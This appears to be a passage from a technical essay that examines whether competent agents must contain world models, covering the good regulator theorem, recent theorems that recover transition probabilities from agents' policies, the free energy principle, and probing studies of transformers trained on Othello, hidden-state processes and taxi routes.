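Richens and colleagues define a world model as estimates of all these probabilities with a known limit on their errors. Anyone with these estimates can simulate the environment under any plan. This is the usual sense of "model" in reinforcement learning, and it is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's.

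The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several of these in a fixed order, and its depth, n, is how many it combines. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either fix a machine through a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to judge which is more likely to work.

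The agent picks each action deterministically, based on its goal and the history so far. If its failure rate is δ, then for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed six times in ten and δ is 0.5, this agent must succeed at least three times in ten.

Under these assumptions the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

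|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and goals up to depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07 if δ = 0, and 0.1 if δ = 0.5. Deeper goals can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, still gives an error of at most about 0.07 if the guarantee extends to depth 1,001.

### How a choice between two buttons reveals a probability

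Suppose a robot can try a sticky door handle that works with probability 0.3. Someone gives it the goal of pressing a blue or red button and then trying the handle ten times, coming back to the door between tries. If it presses the blue button, it must open the door *at most k times*, and if it presses the red button, it must open the door *more than k times*.

The robot cannot affect how many tries succeed, so the only decision that matters is which button to press. The table gives the probability of each alternative.

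| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | red |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | blue |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | blue |

An optimal robot switches from red to blue at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten tries gives 0.3, the probability we wanted. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is within one success of the average. With fifty tries, the estimate is therefore off by at most 0.02.

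A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse alternative as long as it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. Either button is allowed at k = 2 and k = 3, but the robot must press red at k = 1 and blue at k = 4. The switch can therefore come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

Each try adds two parts to the goal, one for reaching the handle and trying it, and one for the result. The button adds one more, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21, and fifty make one of depth 101. Repeating the questions for every state, action and result yields the whole world model. Although the theorem assumes competence on every goal up to depth n, its proof uses only a small set of goals like these.

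The procedure can miss rare events. With fifty tries, an optimal agent bets on no successes whenever the transition's probability is below about 1.4 per cent, so the procedure estimates that probability as zero. An accident that follows an action once in a hundred times would be missing from the recovered model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents that have a limited horizon or sometimes fail need not learn such transitions.

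### Experiments with agents that already had models

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 states. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each length, and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600.

The recovered models were more accurate when the agents had more experience and when the goals were deeper. At depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. For agents with 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and stayed there up to depth 600. Every group of agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but good average performance was enough to recover the models.

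These agents were model-based, however. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its record and used them to plan. A record of 10,000 steps contains about 100 tries of each of the 100 combinations of state and action. If an outcome has a probability of about a fifth, its frequency in 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, and the error levelled off at that value. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered the agents' own models, including their errors. This is a good test of the procedure, but it doesn't show whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

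### Agents with only immediate goals

The error bound is uninformative at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that this limitation is not specific to their method. An agent can be optimal for every goal about the very next state if, for each goal, it can identify which action is most likely to lead to one of the desired states.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Any choice is optimal there, whatever the transition probabilities are. Since the agent might be in such an environment, its choices cannot rule out any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

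The agent's choices can still reveal comparisons. If a robot that wants a door open pulls it instead of pushing, then pulling is at least as likely to work. We learn which probability is larger, but not how large either one is. Goals with many tries supply the missing scale, because "more than 3 successes out of 10" compares an unknown probability with a known number. Nayebi's lotteries, which measure an agent's probabilities, supply a scale with a single bet, so a long horizon is not the only way to obtain one.

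The regulator in the 1970 theorem has an even narrower task than this agent, since it acts once and has only one standard of success. Unsurprisingly, its policy reveals little about the system.

### Changing the environment instead of the goal

In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a forerunner of this theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent faced changes in its environment instead of new goals. They showed that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, one that represents which variables influence which.

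Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a greenhouse controller measures the temperature and humidity at each step. To plan, it needs the probabilities of the next pair of readings after each action. These probabilities could be the same whether temperature drives humidity within a step or humidity drives temperature. The controller can pursue any goal in this greenhouse without knowing which drives the other. But if someone installs a machine that holds the humidity constant, the controller needs to know whether the temperature will respond.

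The recovered model does contain some causal information, because it covers what follows when the agent chooses an action, but it does not determine what *would have* happened after a different action. Nayebi proves this with a pair of cases that we can picture as two lamps. Each lamp has a hidden coin toss that decides whether it comes on. The first lamp's switch has no effect, but pressing the second's reverses the result. Each lamp comes on half the time whether or not anyone presses its switch, so the two have identical transition probabilities. Suppose a lamp has just come on without anyone pressing its switch. If someone had pressed it, the first lamp would still have come on, but the second would have stayed dark. An agent can plan perfectly with either lamp and still be unable to tell which of these would have happened.

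### Agents that choose at random

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops this assumption but requires a failure rate δ below 0.5, whereas the original allows any rate below 1. The stricter limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the blue and red buttons, and then does its best, achieves at least half the highest possible success rate for every k, yet its choices carry no information about the handle. For a probability of 0.5 and fifty tries, the error bound for an optimal agent rises from 0.07 to 0.11, and the bound becomes useless as δ approaches 0.5.

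The same paper shows that much simpler goals are enough. Instead of counting successes, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the handle works with probability p, one success has probability p, and three failures in a row have probability (1 − p)³. Suppose an optimal robot prefers three failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row. Then

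(1 − p)⁴ ≤ p ≤ (1 − p)³,

which places p between 0.276 and 0.318. Two choices have almost pinned down the true value of 0.3. As the runs get longer, the error for an agent that does not use chance shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than the general bound for counting goals.

### Goals about states the agent cannot see

The paper's second extension covers agents that see only part of the environment's state, or none of it. The bound for agents that use chance still holds, even if every state looks the same to the agent. After pressing a button, such an agent can act at random. Because it can reach every state and has no deadline, it will eventually try the handle often enough to complete the goal, though it may not notice that it has.

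The agent uses all its knowledge in its first choice, which still depends on the probability that the handle works. The result requires goals that refer to the hidden states, so that someone or something other than the agent can judge whether it succeeded. If goals refer only to observations, an agent that always observes the same thing needs no knowledge of the underlying world.

Real agents usually fall between these extremes. A delivery robot cannot see inside a parcel, but a customer may complain if it delivers the wrong one. The robot's success then depends on a fact it cannot observe, so its designer has a reason to make it track that fact. The paper leaves open which transition probabilities we could recover from an agent whose goals refer only to observations. It also warns that the theorem might fail if success counted for less the longer it took, since acting at random would no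 longer be optimal.

### What memory must keep apart

Nayebi approaches partial observation through memory. The agent bets on whether an event will occur after a given series of actions, and the theorems assume only low *average* regret over a set of such bets. The agent may fail badly on some bets and may randomize its choices.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8. Betting on it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and betting against it 20 per cent, so the wrong bet loses three quarters of the achievable success. If the agent's average regret on bets this clear is 0.05, it can make the wrong bet at most about 7 per cent of the time, since 0.05/0.75 ≈ 0.07. The same regret allows many more wrong bets when the odds are close to even, because the wrong bet then succeeds almost as often as the right one.

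Suppose a robot is in front of a closed door. Sometimes it has seen a person go in, and the probability that someone is in the room is 0.8. Other times it has seen the last person leave, and the probability is 0.2. The door looks the same each time, so if the robot's memory is also the same, it has to bet the same way in both cases. Whether it picks one bet or mixes the two, its average regret over the two cases is 0.375. A robot with lower average regret must have a memory that distinguishes the two cases.

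Wentworth's memory theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* reached a similar conclusion for optimal regulators with the smallest possible memory. Nayebi's version applies even if the agent makes mistakes and its memory holds irrelevant details, but its conclusion is weaker. The memory must usually differ between histories that call for opposite and confident bets, but it need not be equivalent to the posterior.

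The distinctions an agent needs also depend on its tests. If the right answer to a question changes with the season, the agent must remember the season whenever its latest observation does not show it. If no test depends on the season, the agent does not need to remember it.

Nayebi derives from this a result about two agents that face the same tests. Suppose that the regret of both approaches zero and that neither remembers more than its confident bets require. Suppose also that, for any two histories with different confident answers, the tests include a bet that separates them. Then the two agents make the same distinctions in memory, and a fixed translation turns one memory into the other. One robot might store "occupied" as a number and another as a coloured token, but each memory state in one would correspond to exactly one in the other.

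Without the ban on extra memory, two robots could record different details of the corridor and bet equally well, but their memories would not match. The agents also converge only on which bets to make, not on probabilities. If the tests treat any probability above 0.6 as a confident "yes", a history that makes the event 70 per cent likely shares a memory state with one that makes it 90 per cent likely, unless another test separates them.

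### Partial models and single rewards

Few agents are competent with every action in every state. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, therefore consider only the actions that a state *affords*, meaning those that reliably have their intended effect there. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block beside it, but not one across the room. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that if a deterministic agent plans well with afforded actions, the transition probabilities for those actions can be recovered from its policy, though the policy may contain no information about other actions.

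Their guarantee still holds if the agent fails on a small share of its tasks, but the estimate may then occasionally be far off. For example, if the tasks have depth 50 and the agent is optimal on all but 5 per cent of them, the chance that an estimate is off by more than 0.17 is under 3 per cent.

The experiments concern partial models, not the theorem. A language model predicted the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. With three blocks, a search limited to actions the language model judged possible reached a reward after 2.75 simulations on average, while a search over all actions found no reward in four simulations. This suggests that a planner can do better with predictions about relevant actions than with unreliable predictions about all of them.

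An agent with a single goal may reveal far less about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that maximizes one fixed reward. If an observer initially regards all sets of transition probabilities as equally likely, learning the agent's policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states rather than depth, and m is the number of actions.

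The proof relies on symmetry. With three states and two actions, there are eight deterministic policies. Swapping the effects of the two actions in some of the states turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, and the observer considers both environments equally likely. Ties between policies have probability zero, so each policy is best in an eighth of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore rules out seven eighths of the possibilities and gives the observer 3 bits of information about the environment.

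An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size that Richens and colleagues used, gives about 46 bits. Describing it fully takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so nobody could simulate it from 46 bits. The result also holds when the reward arrives after a single step, if the agent might start in any state. An agent with only an immediate goal can therefore carry information about its environment that doesn't determine any of these probabilities.

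A policy of always taking the same action is as informative as any other under this measure, because it too is best in only one environment out of eight. But this result does not cover every constant regulator. For the golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees, every angle works equally well on the sloping ground, and the observer gave such ties a probability of zero. The information depends on the observer's starting assumptions as well as on the agent.

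### Do the goals simply ask for the answer?

By pressing the blue button, the robot in effect answers "yes" to the question of whether the handle usually works at most k times in ten. If it answers correctly for every k, its answers unsurprisingly contain the probability. Harwood and colleagues raise this objection, noting that success on the goals in the 2025 theorem is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. They also find this class of goals unnatural.

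The objection is correct that the proof assumes most of the knowledge when it assumes competence. The theorem still shows that precise numbers can be recovered from ordinary-looking choices, even when the agent has a high failure rate. Some of the goals are also quite natural. The maintenance robot has to compare its chance of repairing the machine with its chance of finding an engineer. Choosing between runs of successes and failures is less contrived than counting to 25 out of 50.

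Nobody has shown that an agent that performs well on everyday goals must also perform well on the goals used in the proof. A household robot might clean, cook and carry shopping for years without having to choose between one success and four failures in a row, so its competence at housework would not be enough for us to apply the theorem. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also be sufficient, but leave identifying them to future work.

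The proof's goals also require the agent to commit to a choice before it has tried anything. Brooks's robots avoided such commitments by sensing the world as they went. If our robot could try the handle fifty times before pressing a button, it would need no earlier knowledge of the handle. It would still have to count its successes, so some of the same information would end up in its memory, but only when the task required it.

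### From "recoverable" to "contained"

Even if we accept the assumption of competence, recovering a world model from an agent's choices does not by itself show that the agent contains one. Richens and colleagues reply that learning a policy that meets this assumption is *informationally equivalent* to learning a world model. Their procedure receives only the policy and works unchanged for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, so whatever it finds out about the environment must have come from the agent.

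This answers the worry that the observer supplies the model well. With Thobani's rock on the beach, the observer might have to do all the predicting, but here the observer uses a fixed list of questions and simple arithmetic. The theorem also differs from older results that assign beliefs to anyone whose choices are consistent enough, because those beliefs may be wrong, while the estimates here must be close to the true probabilities.

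But an agent can contain this information without using it to make predictions. It could, for example, have a printed list that gives the right button for every question in the proof, together with a route to each state. For 20 states, 5 actions and 50 tries, the list would need about 100,000 entries. We could recover all the transition probabilities from it, although the agent never calculates a probability or imagines a future state. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The paper's title in the conference proceedings, *General agents need world models*, is easy to misread as the claim that agents must use such models.

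*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, like 2 raised to a power that itself grows exponentially. No physical agent could store a list of answers for every goal up to a given depth, so an agent that had to handle them all would need to work out its answers from something more compact, and a set of transition probabilities is an obvious candidate. This argument is a better reason than the theorem itself to expect a usable model inside a general agent, but it depends on a limit to the agent's storage, which the theorem does not mention, and on a range of competence that no real agent has.

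### What this adds to the 1970 theorem

Richens and colleagues do not think the deterministic policy in Conant and Ashby's theorem is meaningful evidence of a model. Their theorem avoids the main difficulty because a policy that always takes the same action would fail on many of the goals. It also applies to agents that sometimes fail, and it shows that how the environment responds to each action can be recovered from the agent's policy. In Conant and Ashby's terms, this is closer to knowing ψ than to having a mapping h.

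The gain comes from requiring much more of the agent. Conant and Ashby made a claim about every good regulator, including those with one simple job. The newer theorems cover only agents that can take on many goals or bets, so they don't apply to a thermostat. The result of Harwood and colleagues shows how little a single goal may reveal.

Most of the conclusions concern behaviour. They depend only on which action the agent would take for each goal and history, so they apply equally to a planner and to an agent that looks up its actions in a printed list. Nayebi's memory theorem also concerns the agent's internal state. A robot facing a closed door can no longer see who went in, so it must keep some trace of it in memory. The theorem doesn't specify what form the trace takes.

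Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This is right if it means that a general agent cannot avoid acquiring the information in a world model. The theorem does not imply that engineers must build an explicit model or train the agent to predict. A model-free method might produce a general agent, and the theorem would then imply that we could recover a model from its choices. A neural network's policy is a function of its internal activity, so the information must be somewhere in the network. Researchers have to measure what happens inside the network to find out where the information is and whether the network uses it to predict.

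## From the theorem to brains and learned models that mirror their environment

As a corollary of their theorem, Conant and Ashby concluded that a living brain must learn by forming one or more models of its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival. They no longer considered it an open question whether the brain models its environment. They also expected the theory of regulation to provide a standard for judging the brain, as engineering had for the heart. Two centuries earlier, people had assumed that the heart's way of pumping was the right way. Engineers have since learned enough about pumps to know what a heart should do and to measure how efficiently it does it.

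The corollary goes further than the theorem, which doesn't cover learning because its proof only compares finished policies. The theorem also concerns S, the part of the world that determines the outcome together with the regulator's action, whereas an animal's environment includes much that doesn't affect any outcome that matters to the animal. Even so, people have used the theorem to support several quite different claims about brains and machines.

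### Expectations, robots and mirrored dynamics

Seligman, Railton and colleagues (2013), in *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past*, argue that expectations about possible futures guide the behaviour of animals and people. In their view, the theorem suggests that a brain must build and use a model of its physical and social environment. This model includes statements such as "in circumstance C and state S, behaviour B has outcome O with probability p". A full set of these statements would be a world model in the strong sense used in reinforcement learning. Conant and Ashby's mapping h contains no such predictions, since it only assigns one action to each state.

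The experiments that Seligman and colleagues describe are better evidence than the theorem. In some of them, an animal hears a tone, and a shock follows five seconds later unless the animal jumps over a barrier. Animals that jump in time receive no more shocks. Behaviourists held that the animals jumped to stop a frightening tone, which implied that the fear and the jumping would fade once shocks no longer followed the tone. But the animals were still jumping hundreds of trials later. Seligman and colleagues conclude that they had learned that jumping prevents the shock, although a habit of jumping at the tone that never weakened would look the same.

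Recordings from rats are harder to explain as habit. When a rat reaches a fork in a maze, activity in its neural map of the maze runs ahead down one arm and then the other before the rat turns. This activity reflects the rewards the rat has found in each arm, and it predicts which way the rat will go. A regulator that only applied h would not need to represent the arms ahead of time.

Thobani lists other uses of the theorem. Piantadosi (2021) presents a theory of how simple dynamical processes could implement symbolic thought, and cites the theorem for the claim that a good regulator must contain a model. By "model" he means an isomorphism, in which the model's dynamics mirror those of its target. Atkeson (2020), a paper of advice for new robotics students, cites both the theorem and the Internal Model Principle as showing that anyone who learns an optimal policy learns a model.

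Atkeson's claim is true only if the policy itself counts as the model. Any stronger reading fails for the two plants that share the optimal controller u = −x, since a robot could learn that controller perfectly without learning which plant it controls. Piantadosi's claim is closer to the Internal Model Principle, under which a controller reproduces only the dynamics of the outside disturbance.

### Organisms as models

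The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle extends the idea to all living things. It divides the world into an organism's internal states, the external states around it, and a boundary between them called a *Markov blanket*. The blanket contains sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, the internal states provide no further information about the external ones.

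Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, use a spider as an example. The spider has no direct access to the flies around it and must rely on vibrations. Let φ stand for the external state, r for the internal state, and s and a for the sensory and active states. The spider's free energy is

F = log₂(1/p(s, a)) + D(q(φ | r) ‖ p(φ | s, a)).

The first term, called surprise, is large when the sensory and active states are improbable for that organism. In the second term, q is the belief that a theorist reads from the internal state, p is the correct posterior, and D measures how far q is from p. D is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

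Suppose flies and gusts of wind are equally common, and a certain vibration follows 80 per cent of flies and 20 per cent of gusts. If we ignore the active states, the vibration has a probability of 0.5, so the surprise is 1 bit. The posterior probability of a fly is 0.8. If the spider's internal state encodes even odds, D is 0.32 bits and the free energy is 1.32 bits. Changing the belief to 0.8 reduces the free energy to 1 bit. To reduce it further, the spider has to act, perhaps by moving to a part of the web where its sensations are more predictable.

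Surprise averaged over time equals entropy, so an organism that keeps its free energy low also limits the entropy of its own states. This resembles the 1970 theorem's standard of success. Kirchhoff and colleagues infer that such an organism must have a model of the regularities it expects, and they call this entirely consistent with the theorem.

Kirchhoff and colleagues add that an organism is itself a model of its world, rather than merely having one. The model is the whole body, including its shape and chemistry, so a fish's physiology can be a model of the water it swims in. They explicitly deny that the organism must therefore construct an internal representation, so their claim gives no support to the foresight that interests Seligman and colleagues.

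Among other papers on the principle, *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) says that a system that maintains itself against disturbances must have internal states that "in some sense" model the external ones. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) comes closer to the idea of a mirror, holding that relationships among internal states reproduce those among external states. *A tale of two densities* emphasises control, arguing that an organism uses its model to choose policies that keep it within its viable limits.

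The Markov blanket alone cannot justify any of these claims. An internal state that never changes is independent of everything outside, so it satisfies the blanket condition while carrying no information. Like the golfer's fixed putter, it shows that a further assumption is needed.

Researchers dispute whether the theory's other assumptions are enough. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) examines a six-step argument that internal states encode posterior beliefs about external ones, and finds that three of the steps fail independently. It exempts later versions, which attribute the beliefs to the most likely internal state given the blanket, rather than to the actual one. A reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), defends the principle and argues that the critique does not apply to part of the wider theory.

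Another problem is that Kirchhoff and colleagues' formulation also covers coupled pendulums, as they accept. They respond by distinguishing "mere" active inference, which pendulums perform, from an "adaptive" kind, in which an organism can change how it interacts with its environment. If pendulums qualify as models in the basic sense, then calling a brain a model in that sense explains little about how it works.

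### Arguments about machine consciousness

Some people use the theorem to argue that machines could be conscious. They reason that a machine that regulates its environment well must contain a model of it, and that containing a model is enough for some form of cognition or experience. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto object that the theorem gives a necessary condition for regulation, not a sufficient condition for consciousness. A thermostat regulates a room and, they say, contains a model of its temperature in the relevant sense, but nobody concludes that it is conscious.

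This objection holds whether or not one accepts Bishop and Nasuto's theory, which ties consciousness to metabolism. But they concede too much by accepting that regulation requires an internal model. An ordinary thermostat senses the outcome, so the theorem does not apply to it. The argument for machine consciousness therefore fails one step earlier than they suggest, because the theorem does not show that the machine contains a model.

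Pivovarov (2026), in *TEVSER*, makes the theorem a central basis for a theory of consciousness in living and artificial systems. In this theory, each regulator in an organism has a model of what it regulates, and together these models form the organism's "self-representation". As the models become more closely connected, the organism moves up a series of levels, with an inner world of felt signals appearing at level 2 and self-consciousness at level 10.

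Pivovarov does not claim that having a model is enough for experience, since the lowest levels involve no experience. But his theory starts from internal models, and he insists that the self-representation exists inside the organism and is not just an observer's description. The theorem cannot establish that such models exist, because R = h(S) is a relation between actions and states that an observer could record without looking inside the regulator.

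### The steps to an isomorphism

The strongest conclusion that people draw from the theorem is that a learned model becomes isomorphic to its environment. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* describes Conant and Ashby as having interpreted their own result in this way, and takes isomorphism as a point of reference for its own definition. Spelled out in full, the argument might run as follows:

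1. A system that does its job as well as possible acts according to a mapping from the environment's states.
2. The mapping is one-to-one, so no two states share an action.
3. The system's internal states match the environment in the same way as its actions.
4. The match covers the whole environment, including parts that do not affect the job.
5. Learning brings real systems to the optimum, so they have this match.

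The 1970 proof supports only the first claim, and only for the simplest optimal regulators that observe the whole state. Each of the other claims needs a further premise.

### From a mapping to a one-to-one mapping

In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025), Alicea, Hough and colleagues recast the theorem as a basis for world models in AI. They describe good regulation both as a one-to-one relationship between regulator and system and as a "reduced representation" of the system. With finitely many states, it cannot be both, because a one-to-one mapping needs as many regulator states as system states, and a reduced representation has fewer. In one of their examples, the regulator has three states and the system has six, so at least two system states must share a regulator state.

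As shown earlier, the mapping must be one-to-one if the regulator holds the outcome constant and no action produces it in two different states. The second condition is plausible for a lock and its key, but not for most of what an animal does. For example, shivering is a good response to cold wind, cold rain and cold water.

An animal's movements also cannot match what it sees one to one, because there are too few of them. A picture made of only 100 black or white dots can take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ forms. If an animal could make a million distinguishable movements, each would on average have to be the response to more than 10²⁴ pictures. Any one-to-one match with the environment would have to be inside the animal, where there are far more possible states.

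### From actions to internal states

A weak version of the step from an agent's actions to its internal states needs almost no extra premise. If the environment affects the agent's actions only through its internal states, those states must carry at least as much information about the environment as the actions do. This follows from elementary information theory, but it sets only a minimum, since the internal states may also contain noise, duplicates and facts that the agent never uses.

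An exact match requires a limit on this surplus. Wentworth's memory theorem provides one by assuming varied tasks and a memory with no spare capacity, and Nayebi's convergence result also excludes unnecessary memory. Even then, the memory matches either the posterior, which reflects the evidence the agent has received, or the bets that the agent must get right. The memory of the hunter in the mist could match his posterior perfectly, and he could still be wrong about the bird one time in ten.

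*Connecting the good regulator theorem with semantics*, a post on the Alignment Forum, takes this step informally. It replaces the theorem with a "rougher" one, that every decent regulator of a system must include a model of that system. It then describes a series of increasingly powerful agents that detect intruders in a greenhouse. The more powerful the agent, the more closely its internal variables correspond to the presence of an intruder. This is reasonable to expect, but only for the one fact the agents have to detect. The example gives no reason to expect them to keep track of anything else in the greenhouse, such as the tomatoes.

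### From the task to the whole environment

A robot that sorts parcels shows what an agent can afford to ignore. Each parcel is red or blue, and its destination is north or south. The robot earns a point for putting northbound parcels in the left chute or southbound parcels in the right one:

| Parcel | Points for left chute | Points for right chute |
|---|---|---|
| Red, north | 1 | 0 |
| Blue, north | 1 | 0 |
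| Red, south | 0 | 1 |
| Blue, south | 0 | 1 |

The robot can treat red and blue parcels alike and still earn the maximum score. If the four kinds are equally common, its internal state then carries one of the two bits that describe a parcel. Its model is a homomorphic but not isomorphic image of the sorting task, and nobody could work out a parcel's colour from it.

Researchers in reinforcement learning study this kind of merging under the name *value equivalence*. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues introduced the term in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). To define it, we choose a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a value to each state. Two models are value equivalent if, for every state s, every policy π in the first set and every v in the second, they agree on

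Σ π(a | s) · [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)].

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. The immediate reward is r, and γ discounts later rewards. The models may differ in any way that does not affect this quantity. For the parcel robot, a model without colours is value equivalent to the full one as long as v does not depend on colour.

Value equivalence is slightly stricter than agreement on the best action. If blue northbound parcels earned two points and red ones earned one, the left chute would still be best for both. A robot that only had to choose a chute could still ignore colour, but a robot that had to predict how many points it would earn would need to take colour into account.

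Merging two states can also be unsafe even if they require the same action now. For example, the robot might read the label at the entrance and then carry the parcel down a corridor to the chutes, where it can no longer see the label. In the corridor, it should keep going whatever the destination. But if it merges "north" and "south" there, it will have to guess when it reaches the chutes. It can safely merge states only if they require the same actions both now and later.

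*Good Regulator Theorem* suggests that the closest thing in reinforcement learning to Conant and Ashby's "model" is a simplified decision problem that behaves like the original but has fewer states. Engineers often want this simplification. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) learned to play chess, Go and shogi at a superhuman level using a model trained to predict rewards, values and moves. Its internal states did not have to reproduce the board. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model as a compression that keeps the physical and causal structure needed for control and discards irrelevant detail. A model isomorphic to everything a camera recorded would be a poor world model by this definition.

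To conclude that an agent models its whole environment, and not just the parts relevant to its task, we would need to assume that every distinction in the environment matters to something the agent has to do. The parcel robot, for example, would need to know about colour if its owner started asking for blue parcels separately. Grimm and colleagues show that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain value equivalent, until only the environment's own model is left. The theorems that recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices make a similar assumption by requiring the agent to be competent at many goals. These results support the conclusion only for agents with an enormous range of tasks.

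### From the optimum to what learning reaches

A learner can come very close to the best possible score without making a distinction that rarely matters. If one parcel in a thousand is fragile and belongs in a third chute, a robot that ignores fragility still sorts 99.9 per cent of parcels correctly. If it trains on 1,000 parcels, it has a 37 per cent chance of never encountering a fragile one.

Perfect performance in training does not guarantee the right distinctions either. If every northbound parcel in training happened to be heavy and every southbound one light, the robot could sort by weight and never make a mistake. The 1970 theorem does not distinguish this robot from one that reads the labels, because a light northbound parcel has probability zero in training, and an optimal regulator can do anything in a state with probability zero.

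Here we must assume that training finds an optimal or nearly optimal policy across all the situations in which we expect the model to match the environment. None of the theorems discussed so far proves this. Those of Nayebi and of Richens and colleagues allow for mistakes, but they assume the agent is competent rather than showing that training makes it so. We therefore need experiments to find out whether trained systems come to mirror their environments.

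### Board positions inside game-playing networks

The best-known experiment uses Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip any of their opponent's discs that they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games. The network received each game only as a list of moves, with no description of the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 times.

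Li and colleagues then trained small separate networks, called probes, to work out the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained transformer. This shows that the information was present, but a probe can also find information that a network never uses. They therefore altered the activity so that it encoded a different board. The transformer's predictions mostly changed to the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against those moves, they averaged about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 without the alteration. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

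The original probes had to be nonlinear, because a weighted sum of the network's activity was not enough to recover the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes worked about as well if they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The network encoded the board relative to the current player, and an observer could convert this to black and white by keeping track of whose turn it was.

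This is strong evidence that a network can learn and use a detailed model of what generates its data. But Othello is a favourable case for the argument. The list of moves completely determines the board, and across 20 million random games almost any square can affect which moves are legal, so the training task comes close to requiring the network to track the state of every square.

A network's representations also depend on what helps it predict. Karvonen (2024) trained a network on records of human chess games and found that it encoded an estimate of the players' skill as well as the positions of the pieces. A player's skill affects their next move, even though it is not part of the board.

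### Belief states in transformers

When the data do not reveal the state completely, the theory suggests looking for a posterior. Shai, Marzen and colleagues did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), training small transformers on sequences of symbols from processes with hidden states. One process had three hidden states, so an observer's posterior consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. We can draw each posterior as a point in a triangle, and the posteriors for all possible sequences form a fractal.

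Shai and colleagues looked for a linear formula that would turn the network's activity into the correct point in the triangle. The resulting points reproduced the fractal. The network had learned only to predict the next symbol, but its activity contained the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew how the process worked.

Another of their processes tests whether networks merge different beliefs that give the same probabilities for the next bit. It produces bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where a group begins and has seen its first bit will expect a 0 or a 1 next with equal probability, whatever the first bit was. But the observer's posterior after a first 0 differs from the posterior after a first 1, because the first bit helps determine the third.

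This distinction is not needed to predict the next bit, only the one after it. Shai and colleagues found that the network represented such differences, although they had to combine activity from several layers to see them. The last layer, which feeds directly into the prediction, did not show the full pattern. The network therefore kept more information than its next prediction required, though its final layer dropped some of what was no longer needed. The network also mirrored what an observer could know about the hidden state rather than the state itself, which the symbols did not fully reveal.

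### Good predictors without a coherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues obtained much less encouraging results in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The true state is the taxi's current intersection, and the street map determines which turns are possible there. The trained networks almost always proposed a legal next turn, and a probe could recover the taxi's location more than 90 per cent of the time. By both tests, the networks appeared to have learned the map.

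Vafa and colleagues then applied two stricter tests. The first was whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination ahead. The second was whether it distinguishes between the continuations that are possible after routes that lead to different states. A network trained on shortest routes passed the first test only about a tenth of the time. One trained on random journeys passed it about half the time and did almost perfectly on the second.

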